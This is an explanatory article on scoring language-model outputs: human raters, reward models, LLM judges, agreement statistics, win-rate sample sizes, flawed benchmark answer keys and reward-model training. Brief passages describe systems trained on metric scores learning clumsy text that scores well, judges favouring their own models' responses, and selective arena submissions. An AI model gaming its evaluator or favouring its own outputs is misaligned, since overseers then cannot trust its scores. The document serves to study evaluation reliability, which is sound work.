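# Judging the Quality of Language Model Outputs: Human Raters, Reward Models, LLM Judges and Steerable Evaluators

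## Response quality and the three ways it is scored

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and large language models (LLMs) are the kind behind today's chat assistants. Deciding which of two models answers better requires scoring their responses. This is easy for arithmetic problems, which have an answer key. Most requests, such as those for explanations, summaries and advice, don't have one because many different answers would do. To compare models on these requests, a developer needs an evaluator, meaning a person or another program that assigns the score.

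In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people and 21 language models to judge two answers to a question from a public test set about why the second batch of pancakes browns much faster. The first answer is a single sentence explaining that the pan is already hot from the first batch. The second runs to three paragraphs. It adds leftover batter and oil as a possible cause, compares non-stick pans with cast iron, and recommends wiping the pan between batches. All seven people called the first answer more concise and the second one deeper. Five people and 14 models preferred the second answer, while two people and seven models preferred the first.

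Accuracy does not always settle such cases. Another pair of answers in the same study explains the kilowatt-hour. The shorter answer correctly defines it as one kilowatt of power sustained for one hour, or 3,600 kilojoules. The longer answer uses a 1,000-watt drill as an example but wrongly describes the kilowatt-hour as "the rate at which energy is used", which is what a kilowatt measures. Six of the seven people preferred the longer answer. A physics teacher marking homework would presumably prefer the shorter one, while someone trying to understand an electricity bill might get more from the drill example.

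Response quality is how good an answer is for its purpose, and it has several parts (accuracy, completeness, brevity and so on) that can conflict. Judging which of two answers is better requires knowing what the answer is for, which prompts rarely specify. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to sort 3,580 prompts from five test sets, and it classed 76% as open-ended. One of their examples is "Is coffee good for you?", where a paragraph praising antioxidants is a poor answer for a reader with high blood pressure. When they supplied the missing details as short follow-up questions with answers, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among LLM judges and 3 to 5 among people. The winning model also changed in some comparisons.

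Cao and colleagues divide a verdict into two steps, perception (how the answers compare on each attribute) and prioritization (how much each attribute counts). Across 50,013 pairs of answers, LLM judges that picked opposite winners still agreed on individual attributes 85.9% of the time. But these judges agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, where chance would give 50%. Differing priorities therefore explain a good deal of the disagreement, but the judges also often disagree about which answer is more accurate.

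### Human raters, reward models and LLM judges

A human rater receives the prompt, one or more responses and some instructions, and returns a choice or a mark. The instructions set the standard, but they often leave much of it to the rater's judgment. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in which researchers defined the same criteria inconsistently or not at all. Researchers also can't simply ask raters beforehand what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out that surveys cover attributes in general, whereas a rating task concerns a particular response, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference only when asked for it. Human judgment is still the usual reference standard, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers developed the other two evaluators.

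Developers train a reward model on records of human preferences. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should be higher for the response people prefer. Training usually converts choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The reward model's standard comes from the people whose choices went into the training data and from the organisation that selected them. That standard can cover more than the quality of the text. Gehrmann (2025) notes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that a reward model may also have to score whether an assistant correctly refuses a request, which depends on the policies of the company deploying it. Two reward models can therefore disagree because their owners want different things. Users can't change an ordinary reward model's standard through the prompt, because changing it requires collecting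 new preferences and training again.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed in words to grade or compare responses. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is everything else supplied to the judge and ŷ is the verdict. C can hold criteria, worked examples or a reference answer. The output may be a score, a preference or a written critique; *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also lists an explanation of the verdict and suggestions for improvement. Whoever writes the prompt tries to set the standard, but Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which LLMs fell back on their own reading of a criterion despite the definition in the prompt. Such a judge also receives only x and C, so if the verdict depends on whether a program runs, or on a drug dosage that the model doesn't know,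 the evidence has to come from outside. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* covers a newer type of judge that runs code, retrieves documents and makes other checks before it returns a verdict.

### Pairs, marks and single criteria

The form of the question matters as well as the choice of evaluator.

| Format | What the evaluator receives | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A prompt and two responses | A preference, or a tie | Which pancake answer is better? |
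| Direct scoring | A prompt and one response | A mark on a scale | How good is this answer, from 1 to 5? |
| Checking one criterion | A criterion, a prompt and one response | A mark, or yes or no, on that criterion alone | Does the answer give more than one cause? |

Pairwise comparison suits small differences, because a rater can often tell which of two summaries reads better without being able to score either. But the winner may still be bad, since one answer wins even when both contain a dangerous error. Direct scoring can show that both are bad, if raters use the scale in the same way. Checking a single criterion gives a verdict that people can inspect and dispute, but someone has to choose the criteria (a list of them with weights is a rubric) and decide how to combine the results.

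An evaluator can be used with more than one scoring format. A reward model, for example, is usually trained on pairwise choices but scores each response directly, and subtracting one score from another gives a comparison. Converting scores into comparisons is less reliable with an LLM judge. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not consistently prefer the first when it sees both together. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. People are inconsistent in a similar way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites a 1971 finding that people choose one option over another in a direct comparison and then rate the rejected option higher on a scale.

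In one medical study, the scoring format changed an important conclusion. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 pairwise preferences from more than 736 clinicians on answers from 13 models. The clinicians also scored the answers on separate criteria from −2 to +2. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B ranked first by preference but received a failing mark (−1 or lower) for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from the bottom, failed in 6.8%. Comparing the two models by these rates is not entirely fair, because clinicians did not assess every model on the same mix of cases.

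The comparisons within single pairs avoid that problem and support the same conclusion. In a substantial fraction of votes, the chosen answer did no better on safety criteria than the rejected one, and surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Evidently, asking raters which answer they prefer does not measure safety even when the raters are experts, so anyone who needs to know about harm has to ask about it directly.

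### Noise, bias and what agreement can show

Any score can be wrong in two ways, and it helps to write them separately:

observed score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is variation with no consistent direction, as when a tired rater gives a 3 to an answer they would have given a 4 in the morning. Bias shifts scores in one direction, as when an evaluator favours long answers. Researchers have documented this bias and several others in LLM judges. Averaging more ratings reduces independent noise but not bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging 100 ratings cuts it to 0.1, but a bias of 0.3 points stays at 0.3 however many ratings are averaged.

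Chehbouni and colleagues apply measurement theory, a branch of social science, to LLM judges. In this theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same score, and valid if the score reflects what it claims to measure. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) expresses reliability as a share of variance. At 0.7, the customary threshold in psychological testing, 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences and 30% is measurement error. The paper checks a judge's consistency before comparing it with people, which seems the right order because a judge that contradicts itself can't keep agreeing with them.

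Passing the first check does little to guarantee validity, though. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted to count false assertions by a team of LLM agents. The judge's question covered any incompatible statement, so the judge could count an agent's report of a teammate's error as a hallucination by that agent. Three capable judges made the same mistake when scored in the same way. A stronger judge or a larger panel would not have fixed this, because the fault lay in the question. Worse, the miscounting was correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

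In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a thermometer welded to one reading is perfectly consistent but useless. They tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, for instance by turning a claim about one river basin into a claim about all basins. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges' thresholds were set so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same under harmless edits. At those thresholds, verdicts stayed the same in 94.5% of harmless cases but changed in only 31.9% of the cases where the correct verdict had changed. Most earlier tests of judges measured only whether verdicts stayed the same under harmless edits. This test measures both, but it covers one narrow property,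 and a looser threshold would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms.

When people report how consistent their raters are, they often give the percentage of items on which two raters agree. That figure can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label 100 answers "good" or "bad". They agree on 80, and each of them calls 80 answers good. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both say "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room they used:

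κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Here, 0.375 is a fairer summary than 80% because both raters said "good" 70 times but both said "bad" only 10 times, so the second rater agreed with only half of the first rater's 20 "bad" ratings. If each rater had called 50 answers good, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight LLM judges, accordingly lists kappa beside raw accuracy.

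Kappa measures reliability when it compares two ordinary raters, but it is also evidence about validity when it compares an evaluator's verdicts with ones that someone has good reason to treat as correct. Two evaluators can agree closely and both be wrong. Gehrmann had LLMs judge whether article summaries were supported by their sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, yet no LLM matched the human labels on more than 74% of summaries. The labels may account for some of that shortfall, since the human raters had agreed with one another on only 73%.

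### One job, two literatures

Long before reward models, researchers in translation and summarization used evaluation metrics, which are programs that score a text automatically. Early metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE counted the words a text shared with a reference text, and later ones are trained models. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do the same job, since both take generated text and output a score for how good it is. People use metrics to monitor a model and reward models to train one.

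In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarization systems directly on scores from evaluation metrics, and found that the systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Research on learning from human feedback began in game playing and robotics and developed largely separately from this work. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the two fields made up less than 10% of the total.

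To test what is lost through the separation, he ran CometKiwi on the hard section of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick which of two translations people had rated higher. CometKiwi is a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, tiny by current standards. On translations from English into Chinese it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, then a leading general model. From Chinese into English it was right 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. Both systems are old now, but the results show that a strong baseline needing little compute had been overlooked. On the summaries above, a model trained for that task also did better than the LLM judges, with a correlation with human labels of 0.59 against 0.50 at best.

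Gehrmann nevertheless wants the two fields to share methods without merging. His reason is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers train a model to score well with one evaluator and then grade it with the same evaluator, a high grade may reflect little more than successful training.

### Changing the standard

The right standard varies with the purpose, so an evaluator is more useful if its owner can change what it rewards. An evaluator is steerable if a person can change its standard by stating new criteria or giving new examples, without retraining it. In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) criticized reward models and LLM judges for compressing quality into scores that are "difficult to interpret or steer", and proposed breaking quality into explicit criteria that people can write and revise.

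Some evidence suggests that it makes sense to adjust a judge's priorities. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts fixed and changed only their weights to fit labels from the target dataset. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one dataset with unusually obvious style differences; without it, the improvement was 3.99 points. This method is related to steering with written instructions, but it derives the new priorities from labelled examples and a fitting procedure. It is harder to establish whether a written instruction changes a judge's priorities as intended.

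Which evaluator to trust depends on the decision. A team choosing between two drafts of a chatbot can tolerate a noisy evaluator if it has enough prompts for the noise to average out. A hospital screening for dangerous advice can't accept an evaluator that favors fluent prose, even if its scores are consistent. Training requires an even more reliable evaluator, because it moves the model toward whatever raises the score, including responses that the evaluator overrates.

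## Running a human evaluation, its cost and its disagreements

To run a human evaluation, a developer chooses raters, writes their instructions, hides which model wrote which answer, decides how many ratings to collect and combines the results. A mistake at any of these steps can change which model ranks highest. GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025, is a good example because its designers documented most of their choices and measured how often their experts agreed.

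*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and released 220 of them. An average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, shown on a 2026 conference poster for the paper, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a document and some screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations. Graders from the task's occupation see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, then rank the work and justify their ranking in writing. A model's headline score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with a human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led the original results with 47.6%.

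### Choosing and instructing raters

Experts can catch errors that laypeople would miss, but their time is expensive. The first time a GDPval grader assessed a task, it took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. OpenAI collected three responses from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each response, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At the first-time rate, that comes to about 3,600 hours and $170,000 per model. The actual cost may have been lower, because graders could rank several pieces of work together and presumably sped up on familiar tasks, or higher, because such experienced people usually earn more than the median.

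Crowdworkers cost far less and do well at spotting things that any careful reader can see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in answers from models of the time. On a chance-corrected measure, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request but 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which take more effort to check. The study also included answers to a different prompt as an attention check. Raters scored these below the genuine answers over 97% of the time, so inattention probably doesn't explain the gap.

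Better raters can't make up for vague instructions, though. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, agreement between human raters labelling research questions was low, with a kappa of only 0.17. The non-expert was the most lenient. According to the paper, this was partly because the instructions didn't specify how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question "substantially resolved".

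In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tried three forms of instruction on the same answers. Their company, Sovrano AI, hired 47 experts to write 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. Two experts independently graded six models' answers to each question. They marked each answer from 1 to 5 on five attributes, checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements written by the question's author, and ranked the six answers. Because the average answer was about 7,500 words long, grading one question took each expert around 5 hours, and the whole study took over 4,000 hours.

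The two experts' rankings agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.34, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The figure was 0.35 for rankings derived from their marks and 0.43 for those derived from the checklist. So a checklist raises agreement somewhat, but it takes the author's time and works partly by replacing the graders' idea of a good answer with the author's.

The design of Arnal and colleagues' comparison between models and people favors the people. For 33 questions, the question writers also wrote ideal answers, which met 94.9% of the checklist requirements, while the best model met 61.9% across the full set of questions. The same people had written the checklists, and they had rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until an LLM met no more than 60% of the requirements. The rankings are fairer evidence, because independent experts made them without knowing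 who had written each answer. They put the human answer first 74% of the time, though the questions were still ones an LLM had already done badly on.

In the GDPval poster, by contrast, the top model beat or tied with professionals in about 74% of comparisons. The tasks differ, and a human answer in EuroExec had to beat six rivals at once. Still, whether models appear to match experts depends heavily on how the designers picked the questions and who wrote the human answers.

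### Blinding and shuffling

Raters who know where an answer came from may judge the source instead of the text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people judged a comment's logic differently depending on whether it was labeled as written by a person, an AI or both, and that these labels biased LLMs less than people. People's confidence stayed about the same whatever the label, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the bias.

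Removing model names is easy but may not hide who wrote an answer. OpenAI scrubbed model names from the file names in GDPval, but its own models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. OpenAI left these clues in because it did not want to alter the work being evaluated. To test the blinding, evaluators can ask graders to guess who wrote each answer after rating it. If graders guess well, the blinding has failed, and comparing the votes of good and bad guessers gives some idea of how much this affected the ratings.

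Shuffling the answers is also free. If one model's answer always came first, any tendency among raters to favour the first answer would raise that model's score. Arnal and colleagues reshuffled the answers for each question.

### How many comparisons a win rate needs

Suppose a model wins 52% of its comparisons with a rival. Even if the two are equally good, the observed win rate will vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of independent comparisons. To count as different from 50% at the 95% level, the observed rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away:

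1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.02, so n = (0.98/0.02)² ≈ 2,400

This sample size is a bare minimum. If the true win rate is 52%, the observed rate will fall below 52% by chance about half the time, so an experiment of this size has only an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% requires another 0.84 standard errors of margin, which doubles the number of comparisons. Detecting larger differences takes far fewer comparisons.

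| True win rate | Comparisons for an even chance of detecting it | Comparisons for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 60% | 100 | 200 |

GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model look nearly sufficient to detect a 52% win rate, but they are not independent. Each task contributes nine of them. If a task happens to suit a model, perhaps because it needs only text and no slides, most of the nine will go the model's way. The usual correction is:

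effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings per task and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same task. If ρ were 0.3, for example, the 1,980 comparisons would be equivalent to 1,980/3.4, or about 580, independent ones, and the margin of error would be 4.1 percentage points instead of 2.2. Hiring more graders would help little, because as the number of ratings per task grows, the effective total approaches 220/0.3, or about 730. That still leaves a margin of 3.6 points, so OpenAI would need more tasks to tell 52% from 50%.

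At the same ρ, it could grade about 900 tasks nine times each or 2,400 tasks once each. The first plan takes more than 8,000 gradings and the second takes 2,400, so spreading the effort over many tasks is better if new tasks take little work to create. GDPval's tasks took a lot of work, since each one went through an average of five human reviews. Some repeat ratings are also necessary because nobody can measure agreement without them.

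All this assumes that the developer wants to generalise to new tasks. A developer who cares only about these 220 tasks can keep reducing the uncertainty by adding responses and graders. For generalising, which is the more common purpose, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends calculating the margin of error by resampling whole tasks. The intervals around GDPval's agreement figures come from resampling the grades within each response, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

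EuroExec needed fewer questions because the differences between its models were larger. Arnal and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their data and tested each model against the next one in the ranking. With 100 questions, a typical sample distinguished every pair at the 99% level. Their test compared the models' scores on the same question, so hard questions did not add noise.

### What 71% agreement means

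To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues converted each verdict into a number, with 1 for a model win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a human win. The agreement between two graders is then:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of graders gets 0 if they pick opposite winners and half credit if only one of them calls a tie. The average over pairs of experts was 70.8%, without subtracting chance agreement. Two graders who chose evenly at random between win and loss would score 50%, or 56% if they also chose ties a third of the time. The experts' average is therefore roughly a third to two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

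Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and similar statistics less applicable because their verdicts are ordered. However, versions of these statistics exist for ordered data, and without a correction for chance, agreement is hard to compare across models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so, ignoring ties, two graders giving verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more on weaker models, which they attributed to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but some of the increase may be due to chance.

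*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its raters agreed on 70.0% of Indonesian items, almost the same as in GDPval, but their kappa was only 0.09 because most raters answered "yes" on about 80% of the items. According to the paper, the low kappa does not mean the raters were guessing.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate its experts. By the same formula, it agreed with them 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than they agreed with each other. That figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for instance when they required internet access. Agreement was lower on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that language models favour their own responses. Lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the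 grader scores those models too high or too low. Checking that would require comparing its average score for each model with the experts' average. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

An automated grader can agree with human experts more closely than they agree with each other. When Arnal and colleagues gave the EuroExec instructions to a DeepSeek model, its rankings matched individual experts' rankings at a Kendall's τ of 0.47 to 0.51, higher than the τ between experts. This can happen when a judge is close to the average opinion, because it adds less noise than another expert would. But the DeepSeek model exaggerated the differences between the models it graded, giving the best one a mean mark of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst one 2.72 where they gave 3.04. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the higher correlation as an artifact of these stretched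 scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Kendall's τ depends only on the order. The judge seems useful for ranking models but unreliable for measuring how far apart they are.

### Noise or different standards

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items. Researchers usually average the labels when raters disagree. This works if the differences are only noise, but if the raters apply different standards, the average may reflect a standard that none of them holds.

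EuroExec supports averaging graders' scores, at least for ranking models. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders ranked the models in almost the same order, except that the harsh group did not clearly separate the top two. Someone who takes a point off everything still puts the same answer first. Averaging works less well when a score has to meet a fixed threshold, as in a safety check, because a harsh grader will fail answers that a lenient one would pass.

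Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that averaging ratings fails for mental-health advice. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four models on eight factors, each from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for a single rater, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223 to 0.556.

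The lowest value was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledges the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said they gave high marks only when an answer reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their marks on those 163 answers gives a 3, which represents neither view.

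Noise can't explain a pattern this regular. Jafari and colleagues also argue that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement, but their own example casts some doubt on that. Both psychiatrists would presumably agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends seeing a professional. If they were asked about each separately, they would disagree only about how much each one matters, which is a question of values that more ratings won't settle.

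The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide, where their ratings lay 0.60 points from their average, than about answers on ADHD, where they lay 0.46 points away. The gap is modest but statistically significant. If a safety filter were trained on their averaged labels, those labels would therefore be most disputed on suicide, where mistakes are among the most harmful.

No psychiatrist in the study rated the same answer twice, so it can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) includes some repeat ratings. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then rescored some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one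 point. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, but three, three and two out of eight would produce exactly these percentages, so the result may be based on very little data.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, and used these to adjust a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. Adding the criteria to the expert's professional background made predictions worse for seven experts and better for one. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is partly tacit. That may be right, but the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, and a small model adjusted by a single method may have used the criteria badly.

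EuroExec offers some indirect evidence that raters have stable personal standards. A grader's ranking, marks and checklist results agreed with one another (τ of 0.67 to 0.77) far more than they agreed with the other grader's. But the same person filled in all three, so a strong first impression could also have produced this agreement.

Most disagreement between raters is probably a mixture of noise and different standards, and a designer can estimate the proportions by having raters score some answers twice. The differences between a rater's own two scores measure noise. If raters consistently differ from each other by more than that, they are probably applying different standards. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of noise, but someone still has to decide whose standard to use. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping the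 ratings separate by approach. This keeps the disagreement visible but costs more, since each approach needs enough raters.

### What raters miss

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong if they all overlook the same errors. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid the instruction from the raters, and compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with the researchers' own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68.

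Those models are long outdated, and the researchers treated their own labels as the truth, but later work has found a similar weakness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who filled in gaps in fluent, well-structured answers, accepted speculation as reasonable elaboration and struggled to spot contradictions. Newer models write more fluently, so raters have fewer warning signs of errors.

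Asking raters about accuracy separately only partly helps. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to the wrong prompt, the raters marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Their overall impression of the answer had apparently influenced their responses to specific questions. Having raters check claims against sources would address this more directly, but it takes much longer than reading the answer.

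A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional and had other experts assess its work. The experts judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, including roughly 3% catastrophic, a category that covers wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, they judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's, which also suggests that a single verdict is unreliable.

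### Voting on public arenas

Public arenas use volunteers instead of recruited raters. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023 and which later became LMArena, visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. Votes are cheap and plentiful, so an arena can detect differences between models that would be too expensive to detect with experts. The prompts also come from real users. But the visitors are self-selected and have no set standard for judging answers, and few are likely to spend 109 minutes checking one. Collecting more votes doesn't remove the effect of any preference they share for confident or attractive writing.

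*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers could test many private versions of a model on the arena and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would, on average, be about two standard errors above their true level. The researchers also found that a few large companies received far more of the arena's data than the makers of open models did, and this data can help a developer tune a model to what visitors like. The arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

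Replacing visitors with qualified people doesn't remove the underlying problem. In the 2026 medical study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians voted in much the same way and still gave first place to a model they often marked as harmful. Arena votes can show which model people enjoy using, which is useful to the developer of a consumer chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence of which model to rely on.

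### Errors in expert-made answer keys

Even when a program scores the answers, people wrote the answer key, and their mistakes affect every model that takes the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a solution is accepted if it passes automated tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. People had already reviewed the set to remove faulty problems before this audit. In the audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged.

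The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected programs that worked. In others, the tests checked for things that the problem description did not specify. OpenAI audited only hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the full set of 500, but at least 82 of the 500, or 16%, were faulty. The audit could not show how many easier problems have tests that accept wrong solutions, because models would tend to pass those problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

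Errors also get past experts in mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338.

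These errors matter more as models improve. If 16% of a test's problems reject correct solutions, a model that solves 40% of the problems loses little, but one that can solve nearly all of them will appear to stall at around 84%. The scores of two strong models may then differ mainly in how often each happens to match a faulty key. It is therefore sensible to start an audit with the problems that the best models keep failing, as long as the auditors also check a random sample of those that models pass.

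## Training and reading a scalar reward model

A reward model trained on human raters' choices can score answers the raters never read, giving each one a single number, or scalar. Producing this number takes very little compute, but the number is hard to interpret because of how the model is trained.

### From preference pairs to a score

Each training record holds a prompt, the response a rater chose and the response the rater rejected. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two collections of such records, one with 270,000 pairs and one with 80,000. GPT-4o made the choices in the larger collection, so the preferences used to train a reward model are not always human.

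Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into probabilities for the next word. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, developers replace this layer with one that computes a single number, r, from the hidden state at the end of the response. The new model can then score a response in one pass through the network, without generating any text.

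The Bradley-Terry model connects these scores to raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become more probable. It does this by reducing the log loss, averaged over all pairs:

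loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The push is weighted by the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B. The weight approaches 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that the push is strongest for pairs with similar scores, but their weight is only about 0.5. Large weights on misranked pairs speed up learning when the labels are right, but they also let a rater's mistake on an easy pair push the scores strongly in the wrong direction.

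### A score without a zero point

These formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt gives A 11.2 and B 10.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. For this reason, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits Bradley-Terry scores to attempts at programming tasks, re-centres the scores after every step.

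A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, since both answers in the comparison may be terrible. Nor does it mean that the answer is better than one that scored 0.9 on a different prompt, because the loss never compares answers across prompts. Scores may still share a scale in practice, since one network produces them all, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Different reward models also use different ranges, and Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks before comparing models. A developer who wants to block low-scoring answers has to find the cut-off by testing it on labelled answers.

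### What one number hides

Suppose that response A has an accuracy of 5 and a brevity of 2 on a five-point scale, while B has an accuracy of 3 and a brevity of 5. Raters agree on these marks but weigh them differently:

| Raters | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-minded (60%) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Brevity-minded (40%) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

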